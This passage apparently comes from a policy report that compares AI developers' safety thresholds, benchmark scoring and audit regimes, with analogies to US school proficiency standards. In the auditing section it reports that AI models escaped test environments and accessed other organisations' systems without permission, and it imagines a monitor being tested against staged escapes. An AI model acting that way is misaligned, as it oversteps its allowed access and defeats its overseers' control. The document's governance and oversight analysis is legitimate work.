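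Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 that testers had attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High, introduced safeguards and launched a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them in 6 of 10. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that would have required precautions, although the company may have taken some anyway.

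Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has none. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current on a page last updated on 2 December. The thresholds in that version cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, so readers who want all of its thresholds need to check those too.

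OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in August 2026. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has separate tiers for the four risks named in the EU's code of practice. A statement that a model "stayed below the threshold" can therefore be ambiguous even when a single company makes it.

### Converting cyber thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to put such thresholds on a common scale. For each type of attack, they calculate

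expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

They then estimate how much a model adds to the total. In their example of ransomware attacks on large companies, where criminals lock a firm's computers and demand money, the starting point is 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 per cent success rate and $4 million of harm per success. This gives $100 billion a year. A model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10 per cent more attempts, and these succeed 60 per cent of the time, so the additional harm is

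5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The additional harm across ten types of attack totals $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public API, which lets other software send it requests. The figure varies with the form of release. The range in the last column covers estimates of current cybercrime damage from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

| Who can use the model | Additional harm per year, central estimate | Range |
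|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download and modify | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues chose almost all the inputs as illustrative assumptions. The main exceptions are the central estimate of $500 billion for current damage, which comes from other researchers, and the 60 per cent success rate, which comes from the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten types of attack so that their harms would sum to $500 billion. They also chose the increases in attempts and the effect of each form of release, without measurements to support them. Even the success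 rate is doubtful, because multiplying their estimates for the separate stages of such an attack gives 8.4 per cent instead of 60.

The calculation also leaves out effects that would lower or raise the total. Defenders can use AI too, but Anterola and colleagues set that benefit to zero. If it offset three quarters of the harm from simple attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. They also apply the higher success rate only to the additional attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 ransomware attempts also used the model and succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the additional harm from these attacks would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

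A bigger problem for setting a threshold is that the estimated harm barely depends on the ability the thresholds are about. On these assumptions, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. Most of the harm comes from simple, common attacks. Anterola and colleagues use a reference point of $1 billion a year, taken from California's SB 53, where the $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident. All three models would far exceed that reference point if anyone could use them.

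Their proposed common floor therefore doesn't rely on the dollar figures. It requires extra safeguards once a model, given a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and fixed test software, completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered safeguards in April.

The rule still needs a fixed number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues want testers to register the number in advance, and they use a statistical lower bound to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But the bound they chose, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so a single success is enough to cross the floor. A model with a true success rate of 2 per cent would cross it in 18 per cent of tests with 10 attempts and in 64 per cent of tests with 50. A company that registered its own number could lower its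 chance of crossing the floor by planning fewer attempts.

### Biological weapons and automated research

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are worded more similarly. All three describe giving substantial help to people with modest training or resources. But OpenAI compares that help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic states no baseline for its lower threshold.

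The expected-harm formula gives no figure for sophisticated biological attacks, because none of its three terms has usable data. Such attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is practically zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of victims would be hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If a model raises the chance at the planning stage from 50 to 100 per cent, the overall chance doubles, but it can't exceed 1 per cent if a later stage succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. Much of the danger therefore depends on practical laboratory skills, which most tests don't measure well.

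Leading models score about 52 per cent on a test of virology knowledge, while human experts score about 22 per cent. Trials of a whole weapons project are more relevant. Anterola and colleagues report results from Anthropic's trials, which measure uplift, or how much better people do with the model than without it. Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 gave 1.97, just below a warning level of 2 that Anthropic had registered beforehand. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

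A single result of 1.97 against a limit of 2 proves very little, especially as Anthropic fixed the limit first, though repeated near misses like this would be suspicious. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the true uplift could easily have been above 2. Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence needed to set a working floor for biological risk, mainly expert estimates of how much models help at the practical stages, but they don't propose a floor.

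Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it could speed up every other risk, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead of harm. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate "for several months". Anthropic's is a doubled rate, which Anterola and colleagues take to last a year. Let *r* be the normal amount of progress per year. Anthropic's threshold then means additional progress of

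(2*r* − *r*) × 1 = *r*,

and OpenAI's, over *m* months, means

(5*r* − *r*) × *m*/12 = *rm*/3.

The two thresholds are equal if "several months" means three. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum of five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months. This also fits Google DeepMind's vaguer wording about progress "substantially accelerating".

They checked the floor with an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained about 16.4 points a year in the baseline period and 43.6 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. This is 2.66 times the baseline rate, well below the common floor of five. If this pace continued for a year, it would exceed Anthropic's doubled rate but still not reach the common floor. After about seven months, the progress above the baseline would equal a full year at the baseline rate. Two nominally equal thresholds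 can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same company, depending on how long the faster progress lasts.

Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. An index of test scores can't show whether it did, because the company might have bought more computers. Still, this conversion is the most usable of the three for comparing companies, since outsiders can calculate the rate from published scores without assuming anything about future attackers.

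### Scoring in 210 safety benchmarks

Most ordinary safety claims rest on benchmarks, which have the same gap between score and risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 79 (38 per cent) explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The others may have sensible definitions, but a company that uses one relies on choices that the benchmark's makers didn't tie to any outside reference. An outside reference doesn't guarantee agreement either, since the five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared disagreed even though they all drew on AI providers' usage policies.

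The scoring is usually crude. In 166 benchmarks, or 79 per cent, the main or only result is the share of outcomes that fall into one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. Under this scoring, a chatbot that insults three customers in a hundred gets the same score as one that tells three in a hundred to mix bleach with descaler. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

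Nearly all the benchmarks (198) acknowledge some uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer, and they usually report a single figure without a confidence interval. The missing interval matters most when a result is close to a cutoff. 143 benchmarks test only single question-and-answer exchanges, and 170 mainly cover risks that researchers already know well. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

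They also show why equal scores can correspond to unequal risks. They suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often users make it. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1 per cent of hateful requests and 84.8 per cent of sexual ones. In a collection of real conversations, 0.14 per cent of requests were hateful and 5.93 per cent were sexual. By this formula, users would get a hateful reply in about 0.7 of every 10,000 requests and a sexual one in about 90. (The paper prints 12 instead of 90, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) Users' exposure to sexual replies would be about 130 times their exposure to hateful ones, although the failure rate is only about three times as high.

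Yu and colleagues built their own small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, which takes into account estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5 per cent of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

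This is a decent argument for letting cutoffs vary, since the same failure rate does more damage in a popular product. But it would justify stricter cutoffs for the largest companies, and is no reason to let each company choose its own. A cutoff based on expected harm also requires user numbers, which a company can only guess before launch.

### Rewritten thresholds

Companies can currently rewrite their own thresholds, and a common floor would limit how far they could loosen them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original version included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced this approach in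 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy introduced regular public risk reports and a promise to require a strong safety argument in some situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors.

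Stelling and colleagues warned against this reasoning before version 3.0 appeared, writing that measuring risk relative to competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". Anterola and colleagues argue that a company with weak or unverifiable thresholds puts pressure on the others to match it. Anthropic's argument is strongest when applied to a pause that no competitor would join, and weaker when applied to stating a threshold clearly, which requires a much smaller sacrifice and makes it easier for others to agree on the same threshold. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different views of good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge whether each company's safety case is adequate.

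A smaller revision more closely fits the pattern expected from gaming. In April 2026, a model met Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with experts. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, accepted that many models already gave significant help in the literal sense. Anthropic argued that a literal reading missed the risk the policy was meant to address, and expected to revise the wording.

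In version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists and so allow a well-resourced team to complete the whole project. This is a much higher bar than significant help. But Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it or worse, so the change isn't simply a loosening. Still, Anthropic's models arguably met the old wording and are less likely to meet the new one.

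The threshold for automated research also became harder to reach. Progress now has to be double both the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the rate it would expect. Further acceleration has to seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists both thresholds among the changes since the previous report. Stelling and colleagues complain that readers often can't tell a reasonable update from a weakening because companies publish no record of changes. Anthropic publishes its old versions with the changes marked, which makes this comparison possible.

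### From the published text to the decision

Surveys of documents can't show how a company applies its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues list this limitation, noting that a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for biological weapons as a precaution, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 while stating that it had no definitive evidence. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the similar threshold in its own framework. The wording of the three frameworks doesn't show whether Gemini was less capable in this area or Google DeepMind interpreted its threshold more narrowly.

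A threshold can disrupt a developer's work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for the hacking abilities of an upcoming model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and required closer monitoring.

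Some of this was also a response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the threshold doesn't account for all of it. OpenAI announced in the same document that it would change the framework. Whether that makes the thresholds stricter will depend on the new text and how the company uses it.

Companies can also act without a threshold. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported in November that Anthropic had postponed a model to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, a risk for which its policy has no threshold. Anyone who only counted thresholds would have expected Anthropic to be less cautious here than OpenAI. But without a threshold, outsiders could not predict the delay or judge when the protections would be good enough. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the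 company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, the company also commissions outside reviewers to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe enough.

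## Audits without a set pass mark

An outside auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures can give a clean report on a bad product. For example, a maker of fall detectors might accept a miss rate of 10 per cent and require at least 180 detections in 200 staged falls. If its engineers record 184, the auditor will find that the company followed its procedures.

Those rules may still be inadequate. The auditor may think that 10 per cent is far too many missed falls, or that volunteers dropping onto a carpet poorly represent an 85-year-old slipping in a bathroom. Whether the detector is safe depends on how many falls it misses in people's homes, which nobody can determine from the test plan.

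The answers can also conflict. A competitor that promises to miss at most 1 per cent of falls but misses 2 per cent has broken its own rules, yet it sells a much better detector.

An auditor needs the company's rules and records to check compliance. Judging adequacy requires an external benchmark, such as a law or a sector profile. Judging safety requires access to the product and time to test it. Checking compliance is the cheapest of the three and the easiest to defend if the client complains, which probably helps explain why most audit rules for AI concentrate on it.

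### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record of any AI audit requirement. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) quotes the main conditions: the audit must be less than a year old, information about it must be public, and candidates must receive certain notices.

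The auditor has to calculate impact ratios, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines for groups by race or gender:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most often selected group.

Suppose a courier company's software ranks 900 applicants for warehouse jobs, and the company invites the top 240 to an interview.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
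|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 400 | – |
| Invited to an interview | 150 (30%) | 90 (22.5%) | 0.75 |
| Scored above the median | 270 (54%) | 180 (45%) | 0.83 |

For interviews, the ratio is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The courier company's software would fall below this threshold.

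But Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing ratio. The company can keep using the software if it publishes the 0.75, and it could do the same with a ratio of 0.40. Discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low ratio, so employers have a reason to improve their tools but also to avoid publishing the results.

The last row of the table matters because the city's rules prescribe different calculations for tools that select applicants and tools that score them. Auditors compare selection rates for the first kind and the share of each group scoring above the median for the second. If the courier company's software counts as a scoring tool, the company publishes a ratio of 0.83 and appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule, even though a woman is only three quarters as likely as a man to get an interview. The fixed calculation makes audits of scoring tools more alike,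 but it ignores the score an employer requires for an interview.

The ratio can also change sharply in small groups. If an employer invites 6 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.83. If it invites one fewer woman, the ratio is 0.67. Nor does the ratio measure whether the software finds good warehouse workers, since choosing people at random would give a ratio close to 1 in a large enough group.

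According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, auditors have to decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law while building software to automate them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they count data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups among the remaining problems. They work for the company that makes the software, but people who aren't vendors could notice these problems too.

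New York's Local Law 144 prescribes the metric and requires its publication but sets no limit, whereas prEN 18228, the draft European risk standard, requires companies to have a limit but doesn't prescribe the metric or require publication. New York's arrangement is better for readers in principle, because anyone who knows the four-fifths rule can apply it to a published ratio, but it only works if employers publish.

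### The audits nobody could find

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of the employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices for applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites an earlier count that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

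The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether that describes their software. A company whose recruiters glance at the score before reading a CV can argue that the recruiters decide. Someone who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or never had to follow it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

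That is close to the situation in which theory predicts that bad results stay hidden. Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, although the law doesn't require this. Perhaps most of the tools were fair by this measure. Employers with worse ratios may also have dropped their tools, adjusted them until they reached the familiar 0.8 threshold, or decided after talking to a lawyer that the law didn't cover them. Researchers would need the unpublished audits to tell these explanations apart.

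The city was not much better at finding violations. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found enforcement "ineffective", partly because of problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews.

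*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's team checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. Nobody had established that these were violations. Still, the two agencies got very different results when checking whether employers had done what the law required, which ought to be much easier than judging whether a hiring tool is fair.

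Complaints are a weak substitute for inspections because applicants who don't know that software sorted their applications have no reason to complain about a missing audit. A city inspector could ask employers which tools they use. A register of those tools, including the ones an employer considers exempt, would make it easier to tell why an employer hasn't published an audit.

### Platforms that supply their own benchmarks

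The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms, and its audits are not specific to AI, but they are relevant because auditors must judge broad duties against benchmarks that the platforms supply. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's comparison of audit rules, explains that very large platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services and undergo independent audits at their own expense.

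Before an audit, the platform has to describe its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance. The auditor then gives a verdict of positive, positive with comments or negative on each duty. Under the Commission's detailed rules, an auditor can find that a platform complied but use the comments to object to its benchmarks.

Under the duty to deal with users' reports of illegal content in a timely manner, one video platform might set itself a benchmark of 24 hours and another a week. If both meet their own benchmarks, an auditor could give both a positive verdict. For the same conduct, another auditor might add a comment that a week is slow, and a third might conclude that a week isn't timely and give the slower platform a negative verdict.

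Auditors in the first round of reports, from late 2024, reached different verdicts on the same duties at different platforms. A platform may have received a worse verdict because it set a stricter benchmark or hired a stricter auditor, not because it treated its users worse. Readers can check this only where the published reports describe the benchmarks and the auditors' methods in enough detail to compare them.

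Even so, the room for comments is useful because it gives a platform's auditor a formal place to write that the benchmark was too easy. A bias auditor in New York, by contrast, can post a ratio of 0.40 without comment. If several auditors criticised the same kind of benchmark, the Commission could use their comments to write a common benchmark.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can have their handling of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which it develops or uses AI. The requirements include assessing risks, considering how AI systems affect people, and correcting any problems found. The organisation must also set criteria for which risks are acceptable.

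A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks samples of the records. If it audits the fall detector with the 10 per cent limit, it might ask who approved the limit, whether the test records are complete, and what the company did when customers reported missed falls. A missing approval would be a finding, but a limit of 10 per cent instead of 2 would not in itself be a finding, because the standard sets no figure.

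The certificate therefore shows only that the certifier found a working management system within a stated scope, not that the fall detector or any other product is safe. It also may not cover the whole company. A hardware chain could have a certificate for the team that runs its customer chatbot while another department screens job applicants with software the certificate doesn't cover.

The scope is on the certificate, but to learn much from it a buyer also needs the statement of applicability and the risk criteria. In the statement of applicability, the organisation lists the standard's controls and justifies any it leaves out. A company doesn't have to publish either document, but a hospital with a large order can ask for them.

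The certificate still has value. A company that logs complaints and assigns someone to read them will probably notice a faulty detector sooner than one that does neither. But that benefit comes from good management in general, and a buyer who wants to know how often the detector fails needs a test result.

### Auditors first, standards later

The largest American AI companies are about to hire auditors before they have finished the standards for their controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what each company should set up:

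- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

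The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The deadlines followed on 3 December. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

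If a company hires an experienced auditor a month before the standards are due, the auditor can warn it that a draft rule is too vague to check. But the auditor then risks helping to write the rules it will later use to judge the company.

The accord requires auditors to assess whether controls work, not just check paperwork. Suppose a company runs a monitor that should raise an alarm when a model leaves its test environment. This is a real concern, as Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. An auditor could test the monitor by staging 100 escapes. If it caught 80, one auditor might conclude that the control works and another that it doesn't, because neither the accord nor the December statement sets a pass mark.

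The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. If they agree on a minimum, for instance that such a monitor must catch 95 of 100 staged escapes, auditors can apply the same threshold to every company. Otherwise, each company may be audited against a different "minimum internal standard".

### Who counts as an auditor

Writing from the auditing industry, Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments "with vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". An auditing firm might check controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks.

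Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and proposes minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would presumably bring Schellman business and keep out some competitors. The objection is still sound, since anyone can check that the published commitments lack these definitions. Desai also wants assessors to disclose their methods, commercial relationships and what they left out, which would help readers whichever firm did the work.

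But the proposal mainly concerns who carries out the assessment. An accredited, independent and highly qualified assessor could still confirm that a company met a lax threshold. Desai does call for "defined criteria", but well-defined criteria can still be too easy to meet. Technical testing would help more in judging safety. Desai mentions a new service that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents.

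Several states are working on auditors' qualifications. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes two new California laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits. The other has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for the organisations that verify AI systems. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme. These measures could answer much of Desai's criticism within California and Virginia. They settle who may audit, but registered auditors will still need a threshold to audit against.

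### Illinois: a yearly audit of self-set rules

Illinois is the first American state to require large AI developers to undergo independent audits. Its law, signed in July 2026, resembles California's SB 53 in how it defines catastrophic risk and in requiring developers to publish a safety framework (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. They must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

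An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer set its own thresholds, as in California, and requires it to comply with its own framework. An auditor checks whether the developer has complied. The auditor's recommendations concern the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", so an auditor who considers a threshold reckless has no obvious duty to record that opinion.

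The bill covers auditor independence in much more detail than the accord does. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so a firm that wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

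The auditor also has to decide how large a breach must be to count. The report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" and list any "material deviations", but the bill defines neither term. If a framework promises twenty tests before a release and the company runs nineteen, one auditor might treat this as a slip, while another might call it material because the missing test was for biological weapons.

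Even so, an audit like this can uncover evidence that outsiders lack. Illinois has the same 30-day deadline as SB 53 for publishing a material change to a framework. Suppose a model crosses a threshold in a test on 28 May. The company raises the threshold on 1 June, releases the model on 2 June and publishes the new framework on 30 June. Readers would see only a model that complies with the new framework. An auditor with the dated test results and drafts would see that the company raised the threshold after the model crossed it, which is strong evidence of gaming. But if the company met the legal deadlines, the auditor may not consider the episode a deviation and may leave it out of the report.

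### What auditors can find in a company's own rules

Defenders of these audits can fairly reply that a company that breaks a rule it set for itself has still misled anyone who relied on that rule. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" because they expose unresolved risks and gaps between written policies and actual practice. Cooley sells advice on preparing for audits, so it has a reason to make them sound formidable. But exposing these problems, which the firm presents as a risk to developers, benefits everyone else.

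Auditors with access to internal records can also find problems that no rule anticipated. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident but were ignored. An auditor who found such warnings could have taken them to the board, as the accord now intends, without first deciding what threshold the company should have had.

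Auditing a company against its own framework works better when the framework makes specific promises. It is very hard to show that a developer has broken a promise to test its models "regularly". A promise to test every four weeks gives the auditor thirteen dates a year to check, but the company could breach its framework on any of them. If such breaches carry legal penalties, the company's lawyers will tend to prefer "regularly". An audit requirement can therefore make a company follow its framework more closely while making the framework less informative. Regulators can counter this by requiring a minimum level of detail, even if they leave the numbers to the company, much as bank supervisors can require a bank to document its own risk model.

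California has yet to settle how detailed its frameworks should be. Under its approach, companies design their own safeguards and others check them, a principle that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". The checking is less developed. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not, and Cooley notes that New York's law doesn't require audits either. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

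*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, is more favourable. According to its summary, SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims about risks and how well their safeguards work. ARI's complaint can still hold, because officials can have the power to check a claim without anyone being required to check it regularly. New York City's consumer department also had powers, and it found one problem among 32 companies.

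The Carnegie report defends the overall approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators to fix good rules now. It says companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law should get them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. That is a good argument for leaving the thresholds open for a few years, provided the evidence is comparable enough to learn from. If one developer describes its tests in two vague paragraphs and another publishes its prompts, scorer and cutoff, the state will learn a lot about the second company but very little about where to set a common threshold. The report lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California has to make early in implementation, and concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

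## School tests, bank capital and medical devices: outcomes where the regulated set their own limits

AI companies have set their own safety limits for only a few years, so there is little evidence of how well this works. American states, large banks and medical device makers have done something similar for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Schools and the word "proficient"

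The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law from 2002, required states to make every pupil "proficient" in reading and maths by 2014. Schools that kept missing their yearly targets faced sanctions that could end with their staff being replaced. But each state chose its own test and decided what score counted as proficient. Education Next's *Keeping an Eye on State Standards* calls this "an odd discordance", because a state could look successful with low standards or unsuccessful with high ones.

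A state under pressure could raise its pass rate by teaching children to read better or by lowering the score it called proficient. Lowering the score was much quicker, and parents who saw only the pass rate couldn't tell which the state had done.

To compare the cutoffs, statisticians at the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) needed a test that pupils in every state took. They used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test scored from 0 to 500 that a sample of pupils takes in each state. Their study, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, explains how they use NAEP as a common scale.

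Take a school where 70 per cent of fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old, meet the state's reading standard. Some of its pupils also take NAEP. If the top 70 per cent of the school's estimated NAEP scores are 229 or higher, the state's cutoff is equivalent to about 229. In general, if a share *P* of pupils meet the state's standard, the equivalent cutoff is the score *c* for which

share of pupils with a NAEP score of at least *c* = *P*.

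The statisticians then combine the results from all the state's schools that took part in NAEP. Two states can both report that 70 per cent of their pupils are proficient, but if one state's cutoff maps to 195 on the NAEP scale and the other's to 235, pupils in the second state read much better.

This arithmetic would produce an answer for any two tests, even if they measured unrelated skills. So the statisticians check whether the mapped cutoff reproduces the pass rates that the state reported for individual schools. If the mapping error accounts for more than half of the variation between schools, they warn readers not to rely on the result without further evidence. In 2009 the two sets of pass rates usually correlated at 0.7 or higher, so the state tests and NAEP mostly agreed on which schools did well.

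NCES notes that the mapping is possible only because Congress required the states to take part in NAEP. The mapping also doesn't show which cutoff is right. NAEP has its own levels, and its "Proficient" level is demanding and doesn't mean "at grade level".

### How far apart the states were

The next table gives the gap, in NAEP points, between the strictest and the most lenient state. The figures for 2005 to 2009 come from the NCES study, and those from 2013 onwards come from a later study in the same series, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026).

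| Year | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 74 | 62 | 56 | 81 |
| 2007 | 69 | 70 | 56 | 78 |
| 2009 | 64 | 66 | 60 | 71 |
| 2013 | 76 | 65 | 49 | 53 |
| 2019 | 38 | 52 | 38 | 45 |
| 2022 | 49 | 49 | 33 | 52 |
| From NAEP's "Basic" to its "Proficient" | 30 | 38 | 35 | 37 |

The two studies cover somewhat different groups of states, so small changes between 2009 and 2013 mean little, but the overall size of the gaps is clear enough. In 2009 Tennessee had the most lenient cutoff for fourth-grade reading and Massachusetts had the strictest, 64 points higher. That is more than twice the distance between NAEP's own "Basic" and "Proficient" levels. A child rated proficient in Tennessee could move to Massachusetts and be well below the standard there.

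A difference of a few points between two states is less informative. Yee and Cramer warn that states with the same test and cutoff can still get different NAEP equivalents, for instance because their schools teach different things or because of sampling error.

### Which way the cutoffs moved

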